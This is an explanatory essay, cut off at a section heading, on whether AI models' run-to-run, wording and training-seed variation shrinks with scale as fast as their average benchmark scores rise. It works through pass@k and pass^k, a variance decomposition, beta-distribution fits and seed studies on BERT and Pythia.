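# Does variation in AI behaviour shrink with scale as fast as average performance improves?

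## Average performance, variation and reliability

A large language model is a program that has learned from a large amount of text how to continue the text it is given. People use these models to answer questions, write code and carry out tasks on a computer. The same model may answer a question differently on a second try or when the wording changes, and training it again from a different random starting point produces a somewhat different model. Bigger models with more training generally do better on average. Their behaviour may not become more consistent at the same rate, or at all, and this affects when people can safely give them important work.

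Wunderlich (2026), in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, used Opper, a company that sells access to AI models, to ask 53 models the same very easy question ten times each. The question was whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. They should drive, because the car has to be there. OpenAI's GPT-5 chose "drive" seven times and "walk" three times. When it was right, it pointed out that the car must be at the car wash, and when it was wrong, it wrote about fuel efficiency.

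An average success rate of 70% is reasonably useful to someone who asks once and checks the answer, but much less useful to someone who needs the right answer every time. If each try independently has a 70% chance of success, ten right answers in a row will happen less than 3% of the time, and the average doesn't show which tries will fail. Ten tries also give only a rough estimate of the rate, since seven successes out of ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 35% to 93%.

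A single try is an even less reliable guide. Wunderlich had first asked each of the 53 models once, and 11 answered correctly. Only five were right on all ten repeats. Perplexity's Sonar passed the single try and then failed all ten repeats, while GLM-4.7, from the Chinese company Zhipu, failed the single try and then got six of the ten right. Of 10,000 people who answered the same question, 71.5% correctly said "drive". That figure resembles GPT-5's result, but it measures how many people answer correctly, not how often one person would switch answers.

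### Scale and the mean score

A model's scale means its size and the amount of compute and data used to train it. Size is the number of parameters, which are the numbers that training adjusts. Models that anyone can download range from under a billion parameters to a trillion or more. Compute is the total amount of arithmetic performed in training. Developers have tended to increase size, compute and data together.

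Researchers measure what a larger model has gained by running it on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking each answer right or wrong. The mean score is the share of attempts that succeed, averaged over all the tasks. Each task also has its own success rate, usually written p, which is the probability that the model succeeds at that task on one attempt. The mean score doesn't show how p differs between tasks. A model that always solves 70 tasks out of 100 and never solves the other 30 has the same mean score as a model with a 70% chance on every task. Users can learn which tasks not to give the first model, but they can't do this with the second, because it is equally likely to fail on every task.

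Models with nearly identical average scores can differ in which errors they repeat. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) reports that, in a test on legal documents, a system called Jev gave 286 correct responses out of 360 and the small language model Qwen-3.5-9B gave 285, but the two persistently repeated different errors.

Label errors in benchmarks also make reliability harder to measure, especially when scores are high, because a model's few remaining failures are then easy to confuse with mistakes in the answer key. *Large Language Model Benchmarks Do Not Test Reliability* describes these errors as so widespread that they hid real failures. After examples from fifteen popular benchmarks were cleaned up, leading models of the time still failed some elementary-school word problems.

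### Where the variation comes from

One source of variation is the training seed, a number that fixes both the model's random starting parameters and the random order of the training data. If a developer changes only the seed and trains again, the new model will have different parameters and may succeed on different tasks. Users rarely see this variation because they normally use one finished model, but anyone predicting the results of the next training run has to allow for it.

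The training seed is different from the sampling seed, which some services let users set when they request an answer. A trained model computes a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word, and the software then draws one at random according to those probabilities. The sampling seed controls those draws but doesn't change the model. Temperature controls how much chance affects each choice.

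Those draws are the most obvious cause of run-to-run variation, the differences between a model's responses when it gets the same prompt more than once. GPT-5's seven out of ten is an example. Setting the temperature to zero reduces this variation but does not always remove it.

Wording is another source of variation. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, give the example of a customer who may write "cancel my subscription" or "end my plan" and expects the same result. Paraphrase variation covers cases like this, where only the wording or format of the request changes. It does not cover changes to the instructions around the request, which can have a large effect. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed a version of the car-wash question in all 20 trials when a short set of reasoning instructions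 stood alone, but in six or none when the same instructions were part of longer prompts.

In practice, these sources of variation mix. In *The Model Says Walk*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) placed the car wash 100 metres away, worded the question six ways and measured which answer seven downloadable models favoured. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B favoured "drive" under all six wordings, but in Wunderlich's test it had said "drive" only one time in ten. This reversal can't be attributed to wording alone, because the distance also differed, and Li and colleagues measured the model's leaning directly while Wunderlich asked for written reasoning.

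*Same Scores, Different Decisions* isolates the effect of wording more cleanly by holding the number of calls fixed. Each model answered the same 30 items twelve times with one wording, then three times with each of four wordings. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 83.3% in both conditions, but the number of items it got right all twelve times fell from 25 to 23. That drop is small and within the range of chance, but it shows how a model's mean score can stay the same while it answers fewer items reliably.

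### Counting repeated successes

Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. If each independent attempt has a 70% chance of success, as in the car-wash case, pass@3 is 1 − 0.3³, or 97.3%, and pass^3 is 0.7³, or 34.3%. As k increases, pass@k rises and pass^k falls.

Whether pass@k or pass^k is more relevant depends on whether wrong answers can be discarded before they are used. A programmer with good automatic tests can generate ten solutions and keep one that works, so pass@10 is the relevant figure. A customer-service system that issues refunds acts on each answer without that check, so pass^k is more relevant.

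To calculate either measure for a whole benchmark, researchers calculate it for each task and then average the results. *EarthRecord* (2026), a benchmark on tracing changes in land from four decades of satellite images, provides counts for an example. Each model answered 226 questions three times. The percentages below are calculated from those counts.

| Model | Right 3 times | Right 1 or 2 times | Never right | Mean score | pass@3 | pass^3 |
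|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 193 | 13 | 20 | 88.8% | 91.2% | 85.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 183 | 28 | 15 | 86.9% | 93.4% | 81.0% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 184 | 11 | 31 | 83.9% | 86.3% | 81.4% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 93 | 83 | 50 | 62.1% | 77.9% | 41.2% |

Sonnet 5.5 scores three points higher than GPT-6.1 Sol on the mean and seven points higher on pass@3, but Sol leads by one question on pass^3. Sol can solve fewer of the questions at least some of the time, but it is more consistent on the ones it can solve. The table also shows that cubing the mean doesn't give pass^3. For Haiku it would give 24%, but the actual figure is 41%, because Haiku's failures cluster on some questions.

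A model's average score often overstates how reliably it performs. In *Accuracy, Stability, and Repeated-Run Reliability of Large Language Models*, Zhou, Choi and colleagues (2026) found that average pass rates on programming tasks overstated what a user could count on without retries by up to 17.8 percentage points, with the largest gaps for systems with middling performance. Even the best model that Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested on elementary questions in *Humanity's First Exam* fell from 97.8% on single tries to 92.4% when it had to succeed on all 16 tries across four versions of a question.

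### How reliable is reliable enough

A reliability threshold is the highest failure rate at which a system may be used for a given purpose. It depends on the use as much as on the model. *New Paper*, an essay by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan on the Princeton research, contrasts a coding assistant that sometimes suggests a wrong variable name, which is annoying, with an autonomous agent that runs an industrial plant erratically, which is unacceptable. The assistant can meet a lower standard, which they call a reliability "discount", because a person reviews its output.

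Engineers often count such thresholds in nines. Three nines means 99.9% success, or one failure in a thousand attempts, and five nines means one failure in a hundred thousand. Rabanser and colleagues judge that autonomous work in high-stakes settings requires three to five nines, though this is not an established standard. Other industries do have written limits of this kind, and some are far stricter. Aviation, for example, aims for no more than one catastrophic error in a billion flight hours.

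Once a threshold is set, the question of whether steadiness keeps up with average performance can be read in two ways. One is whether variation falls at the same rate as the mean score rises. The satellite test gives a small example. From Claude Haiku 5.5 to the more capable Claude Opus 5.5, the share of wrong answers drops from 37.9% to 11.2%, a factor of a little over three. The number of questions with mixed results drops from 83 to 13, a factor of more than six. Variation therefore shrank faster than error for this pair on this measure, but another pair of models or another measure of variation could easily give a different answer.

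The other form of the question is whether dependable performance arrives at the same time as a high score. The same figures look less encouraging here. Opus 5.5 scores close to 90%, but an owner who can tolerate one failure in a thousand would need its error rate to fall by a factor of more than a hundred. A dependable system could therefore arrive long after a high-scoring one, even if variation shrinks as fast as errors do, or faster.

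### Who expects a lag

Arvind Narayanan, Sayash Kapoor, Stephan Rabanser and their colleagues at Princeton make the best-known case that reliability lags behind capability. They argue that reliability will keep limiting the use of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by taking actions, unless developers work on it as a separate goal. Their evidence is a study in which accuracy rose much more than reliability over about two years of model releases. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which uses the same measures, still lists consistency among the areas with little progress. Kim, Gu and colleagues, who study five-nines accuracy, also treat reliability as a distinct and measurable part of a model's quality.

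The opposing view is that agents will become more reliable as they become more capable. The Princeton researchers give a version of this view as one way they could be wrong. If an agent is right 99% of the time, people may be able to tolerate the remaining 1% even if nobody can predict it. The researchers reject this argument for high-stakes autonomous work because 99% falls short of their 99.9% standard. They leave open whether general methods, such as giving models more computation while they answer, will improve agents across the board or whether each weakness will need its own fix.

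Some results suggest that more capable models vary less. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) reports a test in which models answered 1,037 questions from the American law-school entrance exam five times each. Leading models gave the same answer all five times on 89–95% of questions, while small models did so on only 35–45%. When the leading models missed a question, however, they typically chose the same wrong option all five times.

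None of this evidence isolates the effect of scale. Model size, training compute and release date can vary separately. A newer model may be smaller than the one it replaces, or may perform better because of cleaner data, different training methods or more time to reason before answering. Leading companies seldom publish parameter counts or training compute, so much of the recent evidence, including the Princeton study of 15 models released over 24 months, shows only how results change with release date.

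On a single question, a newer model can do worse than an older budget one. GPT-5.2, a later release than GPT-5, got the car-wash question wrong ten times out of ten, while Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, an older budget model from Google, got it right every time. Li and colleagues tested seven models of known size, from 4 billion to 120 billion parameters, and found that the pull towards "walk" did not weaken steadily as size increased. One trick question is weak evidence about models in general. A firmer answer about scale needs models that one developer has trained in the same way at several sizes.

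## How the average and the variance are tied together in pass-or-fail tasks

Even with a well-matched family of models, the answer would depend on how researchers measured variation. If each attempt at a pass-or-fail task scores 1 for success and 0 for failure, the success rate p determines the variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean.

The mean score on one task is p. A success lies 1 − p above that mean and a failure lies p below it. Successes happen with probability p and failures with probability 1 − p, so the variance of one attempt is

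p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p).

| Success rate | Failure rate | Variance | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.10 |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.000999 | 0.03 |

When a model's success rate on a task rises from 10% to 50%, its results become more variable, because it used to fail nine times in ten. Above 50% the variance falls, and at 90% it is the same as at 10%. A better model can therefore look more or less consistent, depending partly on where the comparison starts.

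Near p = 1, the variance almost equals the failure rate, so the two shrink by nearly the same factor. When p rises from 90% to 99%, the failure rate falls tenfold and the variance about ninefold, but the standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, falls only about threefold. For the same model, variation therefore appears to keep pace with errors if you plot the variance, but to lag behind them if you plot the standard deviation.

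In 1,000 independent attempts at a task with a 90% success rate, a user should expect about 100 failures, with a standard deviation of between 9 and 10. At a 99% success rate, the user should expect about 10 failures, with a standard deviation of about 3. Failures are rarer at the higher rate, but their number is less predictable relative to its average.

### Variation within tasks and between tasks

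A benchmark contains many tasks, and p usually differs from one to the next. If m is the mean score across all of them, the total variance of a single attempt at a randomly chosen task is m(1 − m). It has two parts:

m(1 − m) = average of p(1 − p) + average of (p − m)².

The average of p(1 − p) is the variance within tasks, which comes from the model getting different results on the same task. The average of (p − m)² is the variance between tasks, which comes from some tasks being harder for the model than others. The equation holds because the within-task variance equals m minus the average of p², and the between-task variance equals the average of p² minus m². Adding them cancels the average of p² and leaves m − m², which is m(1 − m).

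The left-hand side depends only on the mean score, so two models with the same mean have the same total variance and can differ only in how it divides between the two parts.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives an example in which a model's success rates on a set of true-or-false questions range evenly from 0 to 1. The mean is 0.5 and the total variance is 1/4, of which 1/6 lies within questions and 1/12 between them. If the temperature is then lowered to zero, the model always gives its most likely answer, so it always passes the questions whose success rate was above 0.5 and always fails the others. The within-question variance disappears, and the between-question variance triples to 1/4. The model is now perfectly consistent, but its mean score is still 0.5 because it gets the same half of the questions wrong every time.

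Setting the temperature to zero can also change the mean. In Miller's other example, where success rates are spread evenly between 1/3 and 1, it raises the mean from 2/3 to 3/4 and increases the between-question variance about fivefold.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, studied the noise in score differences between pairs of models on CRUXEval, a benchmark of reasoning about code. The total noise was about the same at temperatures of 0.8 and 0.2, but at 0.8 most of it came from variation between repeated answers to the same question, while at 0.2 most came from variation between questions.

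The sources of within-task variance depend on what the experimenters change between attempts. If they repeat an identical prompt, the variance includes only run-to-run variation, but rewording the prompt adds paraphrase variation. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) separates the two, with terms for the task, the wording, the repetition and their interactions. This separation works only if every wording sets the same task, so the answer format, the scoring and the amount of reasoning must stay constant.

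### Two models with a mean score of 90%

Suppose model A has a 90% chance of success on every task, while model B solves the same 90% of tasks every time and always fails the rest. Both have a total variance of 0.09. All of A's variance is within tasks, because repeated attempts at the same task can give different results, whereas all of B's is between tasks.

A's pass^8, the probability that all eight attempts succeed, is 0.9⁸, or 43%. B's is 90%, because its result stays the same when it tries again. The order reverses for pass@8, the probability that at least one of the eight attempts succeeds. A's pass@8 is 1 − 0.1⁸, or almost 100%, while B's is still 90%.

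Real models lie between A and B. *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of banking work, tested a Gemini model closer to A and a Claude Opus model closer to B. Each attempted 25 tasks eight times. Gemini fully completed 19 tasks at least once, and Opus 17. But Opus completed six tasks on all eight attempts, while Gemini completed no task every time. Gemini's pass^k fell from 24% at k = 2 to 13% at k = 4 and zero at k = 8, while Opus's fell only from 33% to 27% and then 24%. These percentages are rough because there were only 25 tasks, but the contrast is large.

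The gap between pass@k and pass^k can be wide even for a strong system. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) report that a GPT-5 agent operating a desktop computer succeeded at least once in ten attempts on about 78% of tasks, but succeeded in all ten on only about 36%. On about 42% of tasks, then, it succeeded in some attempts but not all. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) interprets such a gap as a sign that success depends heavily on which path the agent happens to explore.

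A mean score can rise because a model solves new tasks or because it succeeds more often on tasks it could already sometimes solve. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, found mostly the latter when they compared a Qwen model before and after reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. They used the 507 simulated business tasks from *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), with 20 attempts at each. The mean score rose in all five business areas, for example from 48% to 62% in banking support and from 64% to 68% in retail. Pass@20 hardly changed while the estimates of pass^k went up, which means the trained model could do roughly the same tasks as before, but more dependably.

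### What an error bar measures

A benchmark score can have a narrow error bar even when the model's behaviour is inconsistent. For one attempt at each of n tasks, the standard error of the mean score m is √(m(1 − m)/n). This depends only on the mean and the number of tasks, so on a 500-task benchmark it is 1.3 percentage points for both A and B.

Repeating the benchmark separates the two, but in a misleading direction. If each task gets K attempts, the squared standard error becomes

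(between-task variance + within-task variance ÷ K) ÷ n.

With ten attempts per task, A's standard error falls to 0.4 points and B's stays at 1.3, so A, the erratic model, now has the narrower error bar. This is correct because the error bar describes how precisely the experimenters know the average over a wider population of tasks. Repeated attempts average out the randomness in A's results, but they provide no information about how B would do on tasks outside the benchmark.

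If the experimenters care only about those 500 tasks, the between-task variance no longer counts. B's error bar falls to zero, and A's is 1.3 points for a single run. Even this figure gives little idea of how A behaves on individual tasks. A's overall score would barely change between runs, but it would fail about 50 tasks in each, and any two runs would share only about five of those failures.

Treating repeated attempts at a task as separate tasks makes the standard error too small. Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 tasks of varied difficulty with 20 attempts at each. The correct standard error was 7.3 points, but counting the results as 400 independent tasks gave 2.5 points.

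### The consistency that a mean score leads us to expect

Since a higher mean brings a higher pass^k with it, a fair test of consistency needs a baseline. The mean alone provides one. On a single task pass^k is p^k, and for k of 2 or more the curve of p^k against p bends upwards. Jensen's inequality, a standard result about such curves, states that the average of the curve's values is at least the curve's value at the average. Therefore

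mean pass^k ≥ m^k.

If a model succeeds 80% of the time on one task and 100% of the time on another, its mean success rate is 90%. Its pass^2 is the average of 64% and 100%, or 82%, while squaring the mean gives 81%. The two figures are equal only when every task has the same success rate.

Mean pass^k also has a ceiling of m, because p^k can never exceed p. Model B reaches this ceiling, while model A is at the floor.

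| Mean score | Lowest possible pass^8 | Highest possible pass^8 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.4% | 50% |
| 90% | 43% | 90% |
| 99% | 92% | 99% |

Suppose a larger model raises the mean success rate from 90% to 99%, and raises pass^8, the chance of succeeding on all eight attempts at a task, from 43% to 92%. Pass^8 has more than doubled, but a 99% mean would produce a pass^8 of 92% if all tasks were equally hard. Pass^8 would have to be above 92% to show that the model has become more consistent than its mean implies.

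For pass@k the inequality is reversed, so differences between tasks lower the result. They also lower the chance of a mixed outcome, in which k attempts include at least one success and at least one failure. *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves this for a training method that learns only from mixed outcomes. Over eight attempts at a task, A has a 57% chance of a mixed outcome and B has no chance of one.

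One view is that agents will become reliable simply by becoming more capable. Rabanser and colleagues accept this for a model that is always right, but consider it of no practical use because current agents are far from that point and researchers keep making benchmarks harder. Jensen's inequality supports the view more than they allow, at least for short runs of attempts. At a mean success rate of 99%, even the least consistent possible model succeeds eight times in a row on 92% of occasions. For 1,000 successes in a row, the same mean is compatible with any rate from about 0.004% to 99%, so the mean alone is a poor guide to whether a system can repeat a task that often.

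Comparing a model with the floor also requires care when samples are small. Milletarì and Kundu point out that raising each task's observed success rate to the power k overestimates pass^k on average, because chance makes the observed rates more spread out than the true ones. If model A made five attempts at each task, this method would give an average pass^5 of about 70% when the true figure is 59%, and the error would look just like extra consistency. The standard remedy is to calculate, for each task, the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain only successes.

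### A model of how success rates spread across tasks

A and B are extremes, and a beta distribution can describe the cases in between. This family of curves covers quantities between 0 and 1 and has two parameters, a and b. The mean is a/(a + b), and the sum a + b controls the spread. When the sum is large, most tasks have success rates close to the mean, and when it is small, the rates cluster near 0 and 1.

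If success rates follow this distribution, then mean pass^k is

[a(a + 1)…(a + k − 1)] ÷ [(a + b)(a + b + 1)…(a + b + k − 1)].

The table keeps the mean at 90% and changes only the spread.

| a + b | Success rates across tasks | Share of variance within tasks | pass^8 | pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited (model A) | All at 90% | 100% | 43% | Over 99.9% |
| 10 | Mostly above 75% | 91% | 53% | Over 99.9% |
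| 1 | Many near 100%, a few near 0% | 50% | 76% | 98% |
| 0.1 | Nearly all close to 0% or 100% | 9% | 88% | 92% |
| Zero (model B) | All at 0% or 100% | 0% | 90% | 90% |

With the mean unchanged, pass^8 more than doubles from the top of the table to the bottom. The differences grow with k. Pass^100 is about 0.003% for model A and about 59% for the beta distribution with a + b = 1. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) derives the matching result for pass@k. Under a beta distribution, the chance of k straight failures eventually falls as a power of k, far more slowly than the exponential fall on any one task. By symmetry, the chance of k straight successes also falls slowly, because some tasks have success rates extremely close to 1.

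Few benchmarks can check the part of the curve where the success rate, p, is close to 100%. Eight straight successes are likely whether p is 99% or 99.99%, so a forecast for long runs of success depends on the curve's shape in a region where the data barely constrain it.

Wang found that a simple version of the model, with a = m and b = 1 − m, fits real results well. In this version a + b is always 1, so half the variance lies within tasks whatever the mean. If this held exactly as AI models grew, the within-task variance would always be m(1 − m)/2, and when m was close to 1 it would shrink almost in proportion to the failure rate.

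The fits also depart from this rule. The best value of a + b tended to be lower for more accurate models, which means that their success rates were closer to 0 or 1, while the curves for very weak models usually had a single peak. Better models were therefore more consistent than their higher means would imply. However, this evidence is about accuracy, not scale, and Wang pooled the answers of models with similar accuracy before fitting the curve. Pooling two models that reliably solve different tasks makes both look erratic.

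Pooling may be one reason individual agents can be more consistent than the simple version predicts. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues report mean scores and pass^3 for six computer-use agents on OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday desktop tasks. The floor and the beta prediction below are calculated from their mean scores.

| Agent | Mean score | Floor for pass^3 | Beta prediction (a + b = 1) | Measured pass^3 |
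|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.2% | 34.6% | 53.8% | 61.2% |
| GPT-5 | 57.6% | 19.1% | 39.0% | 45.4% |
| Kimi 2.5 | 50.8% | 13.1% | 32.0% | 35.7% |
| Qwen-3VL-8B | 32.9% | 3.6% | 17.0% | 22.2% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 25.3% | 1.6% | 11.9% | 15.2% |
| OpenCUA | 22.6% | 1.2% | 10.3% | 12.5% |

All six agents scored above both the floor and the beta prediction. When a + b is fitted separately for each agent, differences between tasks account for roughly 60% to 72% of the variance. Claude has the highest share, but the small Qwen model has about the same share as GPT-5. The mean score triples from the bottom of the table to the top, while this share changes only modestly, so most of the difference in repeated success accompanies the difference in mean score.

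The satellite-image results from *EarthRecord* look more like Wang's trend. Claude Haiku 5.5, the weakest model there, had a pass^3 of 41%, slightly below the 44% that the same formula predicts from its mean. Claude Opus 5.5 had 85%, above the predicted 81%. Two small comparisons between unlike systems are too little evidence to tell whether the split changes with scale.

The beta distribution is only an approximation. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) describes earlier work that found the standard beta distribution too rigid and added a third parameter. It also doesn't distinguish tasks that a model can never solve, which Wang suggests treating separately. Multiple-choice tests cause another problem, because a model that guesses randomly among four options has a 25% success rate on every question.

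### Four measures of the same improvement

Researchers can use several measures to test whether variation shrinks as fast as errors. The table shows four of them for models A and B, first at a mean score of 90% and then at 99%.

| Measure | A at 90% | A at 99% | B at 90% | B at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within-task variance | 0.09 | 0.0099 | 0 | 0 |
| Variance as a share of error | 90% | 99% | 0% | 0% |
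| Outcome consistency | 0.64 | 0.96 | 1 | 1 |
| Nines | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

Within-task variance, which is p(1 − p) for a task with success rate p, is the most direct measure of how much results change when a model tries again. It doesn't distinguish steady success from steady failure, since it is 0.09 at success rates of both 10% and 90%. All models that have nearly mastered a benchmark must also have low variance on it, because the average of p(1 − p) across tasks can never exceed the average failure rate.

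Error incoherence, the share of error that comes from variance, rises for model A as its variance falls. If a correct result counts as 1, the squared error is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success, so the average error on a task with success rate p is 1 − p. This splits into a variance of p(1 − p) and a systematic part of (1 − p)², which makes the variance's share p. When A improves from 90% to 99%, its variance falls about ninefold, but its systematic part falls a hundredfold, so the variance's share rises from 90% to 99%. A rising share can therefore make a model look more erratic even when both parts of its error are shrinking.

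Rabanser and colleagues use outcome consistency, which rescales the variance to between 0 and 1. For a task with success rate p, it divides the variance, p(1 − p), by its largest possible value, 0.25, and subtracts the result from 1, which gives (2p − 1)². A benchmark's score is the average over its tasks. Like the variance, outcome consistency is the same at success rates of 10% and 90%, and a model that always fails gets a perfect 1. Above 50%, it tends to rise with the mean. If every task had the same success rate, an improvement from 50% to 90% would raise the score from 0 to 0.64.

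An early version of the measure tried to remove the effect of the mean by dividing each task's observed variance by p(1 − p), where p is the task's observed success rate. But p determines the variance of a single pass-or-fail task, which equals p(1 − p) apart from a small-sample correction. Every task with mixed results therefore got the same value, whether it had one success or four in five attempts. Rabanser and colleagues later corrected the calculation.

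Consistent failure also occurs in practice. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) compared four models' accuracy when they took the same steps on every run with their accuracy when they did not. On easy questions, the models were generally more accurate when they behaved consistently, though Claude was an exception. On the 36 hardest of 200 questions, the pattern reversed because models repeatedly committed to a wrong answer. The reversal disappeared when partly matching answers were counted as correct.

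With results from many tasks, we can remove the effect of the mean. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), a study of vision models, notes that two observers who are each right 95% of the time will agree on 90.5% of items even if their errors are unrelated, so raw agreement mostly reflects accuracy. The study uses a standard correction, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance from the observed agreement and divides the result by its maximum possible value. For two runs of one model, this corrected score equals the share of the total variance that lies between tasks. It is 0 for A and 1 for B at any mean below 100%. The score is therefore suitable for testing whether models become more consistent than their accuracy implies, but useless for deciding whether a model is safe to use, because A would still score 0 with one failure in a million.

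Counting nines is closest to what a user with a reliability threshold needs. Steady progress on this scale means the failure rate keeps shrinking by the same factor. But the count is the same for A and B, even though B's failures are easier to work around. It is also very sensitive to a few impossible tasks. If a model always fails one task in a hundred, its average can't exceed two nines, even if it never fails on the other 99.

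## Variation between training runs that differ only in their random seed

The success rate p and the variance can describe training runs as well as repeated attempts. Researchers train several copies of a model from different seeds, ask every copy the same questions, and take p for each question to be the share of copies that answer it correctly. A developer usually pays for only one full training run and can't know in advance which of the possible copies it will produce.

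### How equally good copies can differ

During training, the software processes the text in batches. After each batch, it slightly adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the text. Changing the seed changes the initial parameters and the order of the batches, so the adjustments differ too. Even the same seed can produce a different model on other hardware, because tiny rounding differences grow during training.

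Since the loss is an average over a huge amount of text, many different sets of parameters can reach almost the same value. For example, a model that learns to turn statements into questions might learn to move either the main auxiliary verb or the first one. Both rules turn "My unicorn does move" into "Does my unicorn move?", and they give different results only on more complicated sentences. Alexander D'Amour and colleagues named this problem underspecification in 2020 and found that models with nearly equal scores on ordinary tests could differ on stress tests and in their measured biases.

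Thibault Sellam and colleagues later released MultiBERTs, a set of 25 copies of BERT, an early Google language model that fills in missing words. All the copies are the same size, so they can't show the effect of scale. In *Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?*, Zhong, Ghosh and colleagues (2021) trained BERT at five sizes. For each size, they ran pretraining, the long first stage on general text, from ten seeds. They then fine-tuned each resulting model (trained it further on a specific task) five times.

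On one task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, two mid-sized models that differed only in fine-tuning seed disagreed on about 8% of the items, although their accuracies differed by only 0.1 percentage points. Zhong and colleagues split the error into a systematic part and the variance due to each of the two kinds of seed. The error rates below are the sums of these three parts.

| BERT size | Error rate | Systematic part | Pretraining variance | Fine-tuning variance |
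|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mini | 0.256 | 0.203 | 0.017 | 0.036 |
| Small | 0.232 | 0.179 | 0.017 | 0.036 |
| Medium | 0.211 | 0.157 | 0.014 | 0.040 |
| Base | 0.187 | 0.134 | 0.010 | 0.043 |
| Large | 0.161 | 0.111 | 0.007 | 0.043 |

From Mini to Large, the error rate fell by a factor of 1.6 and the pretraining variance by a factor of 2.4, but the fine-tuning variance rose by about a fifth. The total variance hardly changed, so its share of the error grew from 21% to 31%. Whether variance shrank as fast as the error rate therefore depended on whether the seed was changed in pretraining or in fine-tuning.

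Some of the fall in pretraining variance was inevitable as accuracy rose. When Zhong and colleagues compared items with the same systematic error, larger models still had less pretraining variance on this task. Across their other tasks, only the drop from Base to Large was consistent.

### Fifty Pythia runs

BERT reads a whole passage at once, while today's chatbots write from left to right. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed evidence across sizes for left-to-right models. It uses Pythia, a family of open research models, at 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, and adds nine training runs to the existing one at each size, for a total of 50. Every run took 143,000 steps through about 300 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each seed changed both the starting parameters and the composition of the batches.

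Larger models were more accurate on the easier multiple-choice tests, but on the hardest ones every size did no better than guessing. To compare the copies' answers, van der Wal and colleagues used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and is 1 when two models always agree. If questions have four options and chance agreement is 25%, a kappa of 0.5 means two copies choose the same option about 62% of the time.

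Agreement between runs peaked at a kappa of about 0.7 near step 1,000, fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there until the end of training. Most of the gain in accuracy came after the peak, so the runs agreed most when their accuracy was still low, probably because they all started with the same wrong default answer. Later in training, each run's answers became more like its own final answers without becoming more like those of the other runs.

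Accuracy at each size was similar across seeds, except that two of the ten 410-million-parameter runs had sudden jumps in loss and finished well below the others. None of the 40 runs with smaller models did this. If two bad runs fell at random among the 50, both would be at the largest size only about 4% of the time. This hints that the larger models were less stable, but two failures are too few to establish a trend.

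Before their scores dropped, the two bad runs already differed from the rest in statistics computed from their parameters. Van der Wal and colleagues could use these statistics to predict a run's final performance, but only after about 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps.

### How copies diverge and reconverge

Comparing chosen answers misses smaller differences in the probabilities behind them. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared those probabilities directly, using five of the ten Pythia seeds at each size. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If two copies assign probabilities P(s) and Q(s) to each possible next token s, then

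KL(P‖Q) = sum over s of P(s) log[P(s)/Q(s)].

The divergence is zero when the two copies assign identical probabilities, and it grows as the probabilities differ more. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, and one copy gives them 80% and 20% while the other gives them 60% and 40%. With natural logarithms, the divergence is 0.8 log(0.8/0.6) + 0.2 log(0.2/0.4), or about 0.09. Fehlauer and colleagues averaged this quantity over pairs of copies and thousands of positions in a text, and found four phases.

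| Training steps | Divergence between copies | What the models are learning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 16 | Almost constant | Very little, as all tokens are still about equally likely |
| 16 to 256 | Falls sharply | How common each token is |
| 256 to 2,000 | Rises sharply | How to use context, which each copy does differently |
| 2,000 to the end | Falls slowly in larger models | How to make better use of earlier text |

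The loss fell throughout training, so the copies improved between steps 256 and 2,000 even as they diverged. In the last phase, the larger models reconverged faster, while the smallest hardly reconverged and finished about as far apart as they had started. Fehlauer and colleagues suggest that a model may need a certain size before it can learn a stable set of predictions. They found a broadly similar pattern on a grammar test. The last two phases also appeared in MultiBERTs, which lacks the early checkpoints needed to check for the first two.

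In the larger models, copies reconverged on common tokens and on function words such as "the" and "of", but on rare tokens they ended up further apart than at the start of training. An average over ordinary text can therefore improve while copies still disagree about unusual names or technical terms.

These findings support the view that scale reduces variation between seeds, but the flat kappa in *PolyPythias* shows that the reduction can be limited. The two results are compatible because small changes in probability often leave the chosen answer unchanged, and multiple-choice questions are harder than much of the text in the KL test. Five model sizes spanning a thirtyfold range also provide little evidence about how fast the divergence would shrink in much larger models.

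### Benchmark scores at larger sizes

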